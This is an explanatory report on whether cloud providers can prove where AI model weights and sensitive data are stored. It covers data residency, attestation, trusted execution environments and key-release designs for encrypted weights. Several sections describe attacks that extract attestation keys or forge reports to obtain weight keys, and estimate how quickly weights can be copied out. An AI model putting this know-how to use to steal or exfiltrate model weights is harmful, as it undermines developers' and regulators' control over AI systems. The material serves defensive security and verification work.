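# Can cloud providers prove where model weights and sensitive data are stored?

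## What it means to prove where data is

A cloud provider rents out computers and storage in its own data centres. Customers use them over a network and most never see the building, so they rely on the provider to tell them where their data is, in a contract, on a settings page or in an audit report. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which proposes a tool for locating rented cloud machines, compares most cloud services to a black box and calls verifying the region a provider declares "virtually impossible and never 100% reliable".

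Different parties want to check different things. A hospital or bank that keeps records in the cloud wants to know whether they are in the country the contract names, and whether they are also anywhere else. An AI developer that runs its model on rented machines wants to know whether the provider's staff or an intruder could read or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A regulator or treaty partner wants to know how many copies of a model exist and which buildings they are in, because monitoring the use of an AI system only works if it covers every running instance, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). One promising approach is therefore to keep the weights in the data centre where the model was trained, and perhaps a few others, under security that another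 party can verify.

In each case one party, the prover, makes a claim about location, and another, the verifier, has to decide whether to believe it.

### Four meanings of location

In the simplest sense, the location of data is where a copy of it is stored. Most promises of data residency, the commitment to keep data in a named country or region, are about stored copies. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, business customers can choose among ten regions for storage.

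Data can be stored in one place and decrypted and processed in another. OpenAI sells "inference residency" (inference means running a trained model to get an answer) in only three of the ten regions, and it covers only work done on GPUs, the chips that do the model's heavy arithmetic. Ordinary processors elsewhere may still route requests or extract the text from an uploaded PDF. A customer's document can therefore be stored in Europe and run through a model on European GPUs, while a server on another continent extracts its text. Anthropic's *Data residency* also describes separate settings for storage and inference, and by default inference can run in any available geography. For some purposes the place of processing matters more than the place of storage, because a stored copy can stay encrypted. The aim of *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing* (2023)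 is for data to exist in readable form only in the place the user chose.

An engineer in one country can open a record on a server in another without moving the stored copy. Under *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data-protection regulators, even displaying personal data on a screen outside the European Economic Area counts as a transfer if a company subject to EU data-protection law makes the data available to a separate organisation there. Access within a single company falls outside the transfer rules, although the company stays responsible for the data. A person abroad can read the records in both cases, so the legal classification doesn't show whether data is accessible from abroad.

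Finally, "location" can mean which country's law binds the operator. Under Section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a provider's duties to preserve and disclose customer data cover everything in its possession, custody or control, inside or outside the United States. In *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*, the US Justice Department calls this a long-established international principle. Because legal reach depends on who controls the data, proving that a server is in Frankfurt does not show whether US law reaches the data on it.

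### Presence and exclusivity

A presence claim holds that a chip or a copy of data is in a given place. An exclusivity claim holds that no copy exists anywhere else. The promise that European records "stay in Europe" is an exclusivity claim, as is a developer's assurance that its weights have never left a particular set of data centres.

A verifier who has kept some information about a file can test whether a provider has it by asking for randomly chosen pieces, because a provider without the file cannot answer. The survey *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019) dates one family of these tests, called proofs of retrievability, to 2007, and describes a valid proof as showing that the responding machine has a copy. But if the verifier allows a generous time for the reply, the provider can fetch the pieces from a different data centre. *Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using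 Trusted Computing* raises this objection to timing a file's retrieval. A presence test therefore needs something more, usually a tight time limit, before it is evidence of where the file is. This difficulty comes from imprecise measurement, so better measurement reduces it.

Exclusivity, meaning that no other copy exists, is a different kind of claim, because no test of a server can prove it. Suppose a server in Dublin holds the only copy of a file. If there were a second copy on an unused disk in Singapore, the Dublin server would still respond to every query from a verifier in the same way and with the same timing, and an inspector who opened the machine would find the same bits.

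The same obstacle arises in certified deletion, a cryptographic problem in which the recipient of an encrypted message tries to prove they destroyed it. Broadbent and Islam introduced the problem in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) and noted that ordinary information alone cannot solve it. Kundu and Tan explain in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) that a certificate can at most establish that the recipient deleted one copy, and the recipient may have kept another. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) starts from the same impossibility. All three papers get around it by encoding the message in quantum states, which in general nobody can copy and which measurement disturbs. Cloud servers store ordinary bits, so this method doesn't work for the weights and records they hold today.

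How much this matters in practice depends on how easily the data moves. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 10¹² bytes, or about 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10¹⁰ bits each second, so it can transfer the whole model in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A 100-gigabit link cuts this to 80 seconds, while storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the time. Real transfers are somewhat slower. Even if an inspector comes once a day and always finds the weights where they should be, someone could copy them in full about a hundred times between visits over the 10-gigabit link. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, warn that a single compromised insider could take years of research in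 minutes, and these transfer times support that warning for weights.

Limiting outbound bandwidth is a partial defence. If the operator throttles all traffic leaving the machines to 10 megabits per second, copying out a terabyte takes more than nine days, and someone may notice. But the verifier then has to believe that the throttled link is the only way out, and a terabyte fits on a thumb-sized drive. Evidence that the data is stored nowhere else has to cover every route by which a copy could have left, for the whole time the data has existed. That is much more to document than the contents of one server, and even an honest prover may not be able to document it fully.

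### Who doubts whom

The same evidence can be very useful to one verifier and useless to another, depending on which party each suspects.

In the first case, a user doubts a company that rents its machines from a cloud provider. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a genomics firm, an AI service and an online bank. Each knows where its workloads run, but its customers cannot confirm this cryptographically. The cloud provider can act as a witness because it has little to gain from helping one tenant deceive that tenant's users. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider which physically attacked machines in its own data centre would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That seems reasonable for a large provider with many customers, but less obviously so for a small one that depends on a single tenant.

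A customer who doubts the provider itself can no longer rely on that witness. An AI developer that uploads its weights to rented machines hands them to a host that controls the building, the hardware and most of the software. According to Gekker and colleagues, the developer wants to run a model on hardware it does not own and still keep control of the weights.

A regulator may be unable to trust either the developer or the cloud provider. Both may want to hide an extra copy of the data, and sometimes they are the same company. When neither can be trusted, they also control the machines that would produce the evidence, so the regulator needs either hardware they cannot tamper with or its own staff on site.

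A provider can also be unsure where its own systems store data. *GeoFINDR* lists cloud providers among those who need location checks, because they have obligations to customers and face penalties for missing them. During an inquiry by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), for example, TikTok maintained that its staff in China only viewed European users' data remotely and that no servers in China stored it. According to the DPC (2025), TikTok told the regulator in April 2025 that it had discovered in February that servers in China had stored a limited amount of this data. If TikTok's account is right, its earlier statement was an honest mistake, and a company in that position needs a reliable inventory of its data rather than a test for catching dishonest providers.

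### When evidence is credible

Evidence for a location claim is credible when it would probably look different if the claim were false, and when the verifier does not have to simply trust the prover.

Probability theory makes the first condition exact. The odds that a claim is true given some evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true and divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a timing test passes 95% of the time when a file is in the right city and 5% of the time when it is not. A pass then multiplies the odds by 19. A signed letter leaves the odds unchanged if the provider would sign it whether or not the claim was true.

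According to Anthropic's documentation, each response from its service includes a field naming the geography where inference ran. The field is decent evidence against an honest mistake, such as a customer forgetting to set the restriction, because it would probably show a different value in that case. But it is no evidence against deception by the provider, because the provider writes the field. The strength of the evidence depends on how the verifier thinks the claim might be false, so the trust relations have to be specified first.

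Meeting the second condition still requires trust. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the internet's main standards body, distinguishes trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that can justify that choice. Every method of proving location requires trusting someone, whether a chip manufacturer, a cloud provider, an inspector or the owner of a timing server. Meeting the condition helps by moving that trust to a party that would not profit from a lie about location and whose reports the prover cannot alter.

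### Keys, signatures and attestation

Most of the technical methods draw on the same small stock of tools.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it. Providers have long encrypted data at rest (on disk) and in transit (on the network). Data, including model weights, is most exposed during use, because a processor ordinarily needs it in readable form. Encryption also shifts the exclusivity problem from the data to the key, because stray copies do little harm if every copy outside the approved site is encrypted. But the key is itself easy to copy. A typical key is 32 bytes long and crosses the 10-gigabit link in about 26 billionths of a second. Encryption therefore helps with exclusivity only if the key stays inside hardware that uses it and never reveals it.

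A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A verifier can compare hashes to tell whether a machine has loaded exactly the expected software.

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. A valid signature establishes which key signed a message and that nobody has altered the message since, but not whether the message is true or who has the private key.

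An old signed answer stays valid, so a verifier who wants a current one sends a nonce, a random number never used before, and requires the signature to cover it. This prevents replay, the reuse of a recorded answer, but not a relay attack, in which the prover forwards the question to a different machine and presents that machine's fresh answer as its own.

Two kinds of hardware use these tools. A Trusted Execution Environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates a running program and encrypts its memory, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a computer. When the whole virtual machine runs inside a TEE, it is called a confidential virtual machine. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip that stores hashes of the software a server starts at boot and signs that record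 on request. Birkholz and colleagues point out that another component has to gather the hashes and send them to the TPM, so a verifier must trust that component too.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about what it is and what software it has loaded. (Some writers stretch the word. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies it to assurances about an AI model's fairness or performance.) Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, use attestation to decide who gets the key to an encrypted AI model. In outline, such an exchange goes as follows:

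1. The model's owner keeps the decryption key and sends the rented machine only encrypted weights.
2. The machine starts a TEE and asks for the key. The owner's checking service replies with a nonce.
3. The hardware hashes the software in the TEE, puts the hashes and the nonce in a report, and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip.
4. The checking service follows the certificates back to the chip's manufacturer and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
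5. If everything matches, the owner releases the key to the TEE, which decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Birkholz and colleagues use "verifier" only for the checking service in this exchange and call the party that acts on its result the "relying party". One organisation often fills both roles.

A report of this kind can cover the processor model, the version of its built-in code and the state of the software at launch, but not the machine's location. Rezabek and colleagues start from the problem that a genuine chip in an operator's own basement produces a report just as valid as one in a guarded data centre, because the signature only certifies what code is running.

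## Confidential computing for model weights

An AI developer can use attestation to decide which machines get the key to its model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how to design a system that does this.

The paper considers three parties: a model owner who has the weights, a user who has prompts, and a service provider who has the machines. The owner and the user each want to keep their data secret from everyone else, and the provider wants to assure them that it cannot see their data. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, would avoid exposing the weights, but according to the paper it is not yet practical for large models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted on the provider's hardware, and the design decrypts them only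 inside a TEE.

### How the key reaches the machine

The owner encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. Usually, one key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside a key management service, encrypts the first.

In the paper's reference design, the TEE runs a generic loader that fetches a model, decrypts it and runs it. Anyone with the program file could extract secrets from it, so the loader contains none. All the parties can therefore read its source code. The owner enters the loader's hash in the key service's policy, the list of conditions a machine has to meet. The key service checks the machine's attestation report and releases the weights key only if the measurements match the policy. The design also protects the key on its way to the TEE. Before the hardware signs the report, the loader creates a new pair of keys and puts the public key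 in the report. It then sends the report and the encrypted weights key to the key service through the provider's own software, because the TEE has no other connection to the outside. If the report passes, the service decrypts the weights key, encrypts it again with the public key from the report, and sends it back. The loader decrypts the key with its private key, then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

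The provider relays every message, so without the fresh key pair it could forward a genuine report and keep the weights key sent in reply.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, the owner can keep the service offline except when a machine has to load the weights. Refusing a key takes effect only when a machine next needs to decrypt the weights file, so a machine that has already loaded the weights can keep using them until then.

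### Who controls the key

The key service can run in three places, and the choice affects whom the owner has to trust. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, which often has built-in support for checking attestation. But an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the policy and have the service decrypt the weights without a TEE. The provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service, so an owner who adopted confidential computing out of doubt about the provider would still have to trust it.

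AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers TEEs called Nitro Enclaves that work with its key management service. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a review by a security company, describes how a key's owner can write a policy that forbids everyone, including the owner, from changing it, but AWS support can still restore the default policy on request. Trail of Bits knows of no public log of policy changes, and it counts AWS insiders as possible attackers. Someone who sees a strict policy today therefore can't confirm that the same policy was in force last week.

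The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine. The owner then has to protect a connection over the internet and write the code that checks attestation reports, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider difficult to get right. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to the paper, RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. This option is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage for keeping a key across restarts.

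### Joining the processor to the GPU

A TEE on the main processor (CPU) is not enough to protect an AI model's weights, because the weights also have to reach the GPU. One approach is to attach an ordinary GPU to the CPU's TEE and block all other access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight", because the weights travel between the two chips unencrypted.

Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have their own confidential-computing features. The key can then go directly to the GPU, with the CPU passing along data it cannot read. Alternatively, the CPU's TEE can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the GPU. The second arrangement has two TEEs, each with its own evidence, and a verifier has to know that both sets of evidence come from the same system. Otherwise the provider could show a valid report from a protected GPU while sending the weights to an unprotected one.

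The security company CENSUS tested this arrangement on early-access Google Cloud machines with H100s and Intel processors using TDX, Intel's confidential virtual machine technology. CENSUS reports in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so the testers joined the two checks by hand. The server created a certificate for an encrypted connection and put the certificate's hash and the client's nonce in the CPU's attestation report. The client checked that report, connected to the server that had the matching certificate, and obtained the GPU's evidence over the same connection. Nvidia's attestation service checked the GPU. The client believes that the GPU belongs to the attested machine because attested software on the CPU collected the GPU's evidence.

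The attestation generally worked as intended, but CENSUS found several places where a verifier has to take something on trust:

- **The GPU driver.** The GPU's signed measurements cover its firmware, but not the integrity of the driver, the software on the CPU that controls the GPU and helps set up its encryption. A malicious driver could undermine the protection, so the CPU's side of the attestation has to cover it.
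- **Closed code.** Google provided a way to check the virtual machine's boot firmware but not its source code. Intel had no published method for rebuilding the TDX module, the code that isolates the virtual machine. A verifier could compare the module's hash with a known value without being able to tell what code the hash stood for. (CENSUS did manage to rebuild the Intel component that signs the reports, and its hash matched.)
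- **Intel's signing power.** Intel could alter a report and sign it again without breaking the chain of certificates. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but it means that the evidence is no stronger than Intel's honesty and security.

Large models pose a further problem because their weights don't fit on one GPU. Confidential Space, Google's product for running attested programs, supports only a single H100, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between GPUs out of their design, and in the CENSUS test the driver did not yet support direct transfers between GPUs in confidential mode. Other clouds or newer chips may allow more, but neither the paper nor the test shows a complete chain for a model of that size.

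### Deployments

In May 2025, Stanford's Hazy Research group still had to write its own software to protect the whole path from a user's laptop to a cloud GPU. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that no off-the-shelf code existed, and that turning on confidential mode in an H100 and an AMD processor did not secure the messages sent to them.

The AI developer Cohere now sells a service of this kind, called Model Vault Encrypted. Unlike in the key-release design, the customer does the checking and the secret is the customer's prompt, but the evidence is much the same. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a proxy program on the customer's computers that connects only after the attestation passes. If the service runs on AMD processors, the proxy sends a nonce, checks the CPU's evidence against AMD's certificates, and uses Nvidia's service to compare the GPU's measurements with reference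 values. If the service runs on Intel processors, Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. The proxy then encrypts the prompt with a public key that the attestation covers, and only the attested machine has the matching private key.

Cohere's system covers both chips on either path, so the joint check that CENSUS had to assemble by hand in 2025 is now part of a commercial product. Cohere also addresses some of the closed code by publishing the source of the software in the vault and building it reproducibly, so anyone can compile the source and get the same hash. The approved hashes appear in signed releases, and the signatures are recorded in a public log. A customer still has to trust the chips and any firmware their manufacturers keep closed.

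*Confidential Inference Systems*, Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, lists design principles and risks but does not describe the servers that run Claude. Cohere has published its attestation process and the policies that go with it. Google Cloud has released software that customers can build into their own applications to encrypt prompts to an attested inference server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a 2026 essay that cites *Confidential Inference Systems*, predicts that this architecture will eventually be the default for online AI. It argues that adopting it would help frontier developers protect their weights, because a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' queries.

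### What each party still has to trust

The model owner no longer has to trust everyone with access to the provider's servers, but it must still trust the chip manufacturers, the loader and the key service. It must also trust whoever compiles the loader, because a provider that compiled it could add a function that leaks the weights, even if the published source code were harmless. Reproducible builds solve this by letting each party compile the loader and compare hashes.

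The policy needs maintenance too. If it still accepts an old loader with a known flaw, an attacker may be able to run that version and use it to obtain the weights. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy that reviewed Confidential Space, warned that a policy missing one check could admit a debug image, a version of the system meant for testing. Google's documentation covers the check, but NCC Group thought readers might not appreciate its importance.

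A user has to trust the same chips, and has to trust the loader not to store or forward the prompt. A user who cannot audit the loader also has to trust the model owner. In some versions of the design, the provider decrypts prompts before passing them to the TEE, so only the weights are protected from the provider.

The cloud provider has less to lose because the secrets belong to others, but it still needs assurance that a loader written by the model owner will not leak its customers' data. The model owner and the customers in turn depend on the provider's guarantee that the hardware measures software correctly and that nobody has stolen the signing keys.

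Clouds differ in whether the same company controls both the attestation keys and the data center. On machines using Intel's technology, Intel controls the keys and the cloud provider controls the data center. AWS controls both for Nitro Enclaves, and Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) concludes that a customer must trust AWS completely. An AWS attestation is therefore most useful to people who trust AWS but not its customer.

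### Limiting use and showing location

If the key service works properly, the weights are usable only on machines that meet its policy. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted model as "inert" until it reaches an attested machine. This may be enough for a developer concerned about theft, although a thief can keep the encrypted file and hope to get the key or break the encryption later.

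However, the conditions in the policy are usually about hardware and software, which can be the same in Frankfurt and Singapore, so passing does not show which city the machine is in. Cohere's attestation checks whether the hardware is genuine, whether its configuration is secure and whether it is running the expected code. A machine in any country can pass all three checks. Location also affects how far the attestation can be trusted, because physical access to a machine makes attacks such as TEE.fail possible.

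The design provides even less evidence about other copies of the weights. Developers normally finish training with unencrypted weights on their own storage, then encrypt a copy for use in the cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that insecure backups may expose the weights, and their paper covers only the period when the model is running. They mention destroying the unencrypted weights after encryption, but a developer cannot prove it has done so.

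The paper also mentions training the model inside a TEE and encrypting the weights before they leave it. This would be more useful to a verifier concerned with exclusivity. If the key was created inside a TEE, every program with access to the readable weights ran in one, and the verifier had audited all of those programs, the attestations would be evidence that no readable copy had ever left protected memory. The verifier would need records from the start of training onwards, and would have to believe that none of the TEEs had failed in that time. The paper leaves the design of such a training system out of scope.

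Attestation from the approved machines would not reveal a readable copy of the weights kept in another building. This matters a great deal to a regulator who doubts the owner, because the owner writes the policy, may hold the key, and may have such a copy. It matters little to an owner who doubts its cloud provider, since the owner presumably knows which copies it kept.

### Region fields in attestation tokens

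A cloud provider can add a location to the attestation. Google's attestation token for confidential virtual machines includes a "zone" field, which names a part of Google's network of data centres, according to Google Cloud. On Intel machines, the token also contains measurements from Intel's hardware, which cover things like the firmware, kernel and boot settings, but not location. Google issues and signs the whole token, so the zone is Google's statement, even though it appears next to values from an Intel chip.

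An owner can use this field to control the release of a key. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives the example of a policy that accepts a machine only if its zone is "us-central1-a", and links the field to the zone setting that the program's operator chooses. Google also supplies the zone in a format that AWS access policies can use, so an owner could keep its key at AWS and release it only to a Google machine in a particular zone. Google would no longer hold the key, but AWS would still rely on Google for the machine's location.

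AWS's own attestations have no equivalent field. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements for an enclave: its image file, its kernel, its application, the access role of the machine it runs on, that machine's ID, and the certificate used to sign the image. The machine ID could lead to a location, but only through AWS's records. AWS also offers attestation for whole virtual machines through a TPM. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes a format with a timestamp, measurements and certificates, but no region or zone. The format has optional fields for the customer's data, which AWS's signature also covers, but if a customer wrote "Frankfurt" in one of them, the signature would show only that the attested machine had supplied the word.

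The certificates that accompany an AWS attestation may indicate location, but AWS issues them too, so a place name in one is still AWS's own claim rather than independent evidence. Documentation on Lib.rs for a third-party package that handles these attestations refers to certificates for individual zones, and its test examples come from the region "eu-central-1".

Microsoft's *Claim sets*, which lists the fields in Azure's attestation tokens, has no field for the attested machine's region or zone. Microsoft says the service that signs these tokens currently supports only machines in its own cloud, so a valid token is some evidence of which provider hosts the machine. For AMD machines, the token also shows whether migration support is enabled, which matters because a virtual machine that can migrate may not stay on the hardware where it was attested.

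The value of Google's zone field depends on whom the verifier doubts. Suppose a hospital uses an AI company that rents machines from Google and has promised to run them in Europe. If the company had rented in Iowa, the token would probably name an American zone, and the company could not change it without invalidating Google's signature. The field is therefore good evidence if the hospital trusts Google and has checked that the token belongs to the machine handling its data. A hospital that suspects Google of misreporting its own zones would need someone else to confirm where the machine is. Google's tokens for Confidential Space include a unique identifier for the GPU, which an outside party could in principle match against its own record of where that chip is installed. Proof of Cloud is one attempt to link an attested machine to a provider.

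## TEE.fail and what physical access does to attestation

An attestation report is credible only while the key that signs it stays inside the hardware. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed an attack that extracts the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) describes taking attestation keys from Intel servers and using them to sign false reports that passed as genuine.

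The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A small device called an interposer, placed between the processor and the memory, lets the attacker observe the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. The lower cost makes more attackers possible, because a single data-centre technician can afford $1,000, though the saving hardly matters to a government that wants a frontier developer's weights.

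The attack works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, names the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. On Intel machines, the attack defeats both TDX and SGX, an older technology that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The researchers took attestation keys from servers with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, so a customer who insisted on fully patched machines would have accepted those servers. On AMD's Zen 5 server chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. This breaks the virtual machine's secrecy but is not the same as stealing AMD's attestation key. The attack also affects Nvidia's confidential computing, through the Intel processors that attest to the GPUs.

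Two other attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on the older DDR4 memory, which left open whether DDR5 servers were safe. WireTap, by some of the researchers behind TEE.fail, extracted an SGX signing key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, cost less than 50 euros and worked against both Intel and AMD. The two companies had issued software fixes for an attack the Leuven team published in 2024, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

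### Why encrypting the memory was not enough

Server TEEs encrypt data in memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory cannot read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. For some programs, including those that handle signing keys, these repetitions are enough to work out the secret.

The processor also cannot check that the data it reads back is the latest version. An old value still decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

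The vendors accepted these weaknesses in exchange for capacity. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but covered no more than 512 megabytes. Server chips have to cover up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption on current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level code inside the chip. They expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

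### What a forged attestation allows

An attacker who has the key from one Intel server can sign a report on any computer and choose its contents. The report can list the approved software, include the verifier's nonce and carry a valid certificate chain back to Intel, even though the work runs on a machine with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report whose software measurements were nonsense. Intel's standard verification procedure still accepted it at the highest rating.

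When only the CPU's report ties the GPU to the attested server, as in the CENSUS test, a failure of the CPU's attestation makes the GPU's unreliable too. Without breaking the GPU, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while still passing Nvidia's check. A customer would have seen valid evidence for both chips and sent prompts that the operator could read.

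None of these demonstrations involved stealing a model, but the key-release design from the previous section would have the same problem, because a forged report would make the key service encrypt the weights key for the attacker's machine. Suppose the policy accepted any genuine Intel processor. A thief who had an encrypted copy of the weights and could reach the key service could then obtain the key using a signing key from any other Intel server, perhaps one the thief had bought, without touching the server that normally runs the model. The owner can reduce this risk by accepting only particular chips or by keeping the key service offline between uses.

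A valid report no longer shows that the work is happening on the chip whose key signed it, which undermines location claims. Even if a list places that chip in Frankfurt, the verifier may be talking to a computer in another country.

### The vendors' reply

Intel said TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It had responded to WireTap the same way, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

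The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He grants that the attacks need physical access but replies that such hardware is supposed to protect against exactly that threat. Confidential computing does promise to keep data private even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to every machine it owns. The vendors' technical documents promise less. Chuang and colleagues cite papers in which Intel and AMD disclaim complete protection against physical attackers, and they describe server TEEs as designed for data centres where the operator handles physical security.

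The vendors' position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre. Few products withstand an attacker who can take them apart, and the remaining protection, against intruders who get in over the network and against other customers on the same machine, is worth having. The difficulty is that attestation does not show whether the building is guarded. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls the missing piece custody: who physically controls the hardware, and whether it is protected from tampering. The essay points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can start that firmware on their own Intel server and get an Intel report just like one from Google's data centre. (This does not apply to the tokens that Google itself signs.)

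Research that builds on these chips often adopts the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest properties of large AI models using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, places memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs out of scope. That is a normal assumption in a research paper, but a regulator using such a system to check on a developer would need another way to rule those attacks out.

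### Attacks since TEE.fail

In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, another physical attack on DDR5 servers. It costs $159 in parts and exploits the lack of a check on whether data is current. It affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel SGX. The attacker has to control the server's software and briefly visit the server once to install a device, but can carry out the rest of the attack in software.

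TEE.fail slowed the memory down to watch it, which somebody might notice, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. On TDX, DDRop lets an attacker read another customer's protected memory and pass off their own virtual machine as a trusted one. The second attack also works in TDX's stronger, optional protection mode. Real Intel hardware signs the report containing the false measurement, so the attack doesn't need a stolen key and revoking stolen keys would not stop it.

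The vendors' exclusion doesn't cover three other attacks from 2026, because they need no physical access:

- **First-generation SEV-SNP chips.** Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked AMD's Milan processors using only control of the host's software and firmware. AMD designed its attestation keys so that a machine running old, flawed firmware could not pass itself off as updated. Shen and Qin obtained the root secret behind those keys, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version.
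- **Mior.** This attack also lets a malicious host read and change the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines, or forge valid attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) traces it to the way the host can redirect the security processor's memory traffic during start-up.
- **Skyfall.** Privileged software on the host can recover data belonging to a confidential virtual machine from inside the processor, according to *SKYFALL*. It exposes data, but its published results do not include forged attestations.

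Vendors treat flaws like these as theirs to fix. AMD issued a security brief in May 2026 on the first of the two vulnerabilities that Shen and Qin combined, and it assigned Skyfall an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. But a fix helps remote customers only if they can tell that the machine has it. It is now doubtful that they can on Milan, because a forged report can be identical to one from an up-to-date machine. A cautious verifier would probably stop accepting Milan chips when the operator is the suspected attacker.

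Researchers have also found a weakness in how customers connect to attested machines. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual method of encrypting internet connections. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on whether the software is intact rather than where the server is.

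### Who runs the server

How much these attacks should worry a verifier depends mostly on the operator. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest operator always passes an attestation check. If one dishonest operator in a thousand could forge a pass, a pass would multiply the odds that the operator is honest by 1,000. If half of them could, it would only double the odds. The published attacks have made forgery cheap, so the share of dishonest operators who could forge a pass now depends on who has physical access to the machines and whether anyone would stop them.

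Outsiders have little chance of physically tampering with servers at a large cloud provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and argues that planting an interposer would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. Google also has a great deal to lose if such tampering were discovered. Many customers already rely on their cloud provider being trustworthy. When a different attack on TDX, which required control of the host, appeared in October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concluded that Flashbots' products were not directly affected because Flashbots used cloud providers it trusted not to behave maliciously.

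That is a sensible conclusion, but it means trusting the cloud provider again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. It also leaves some routes to the hardware open. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and access that a government compels. A company worried about ordinary theft may accept those risks, but a developer trying to protect its weights from a state has more reason to worry, particularly if the data centre is in that state's territory.

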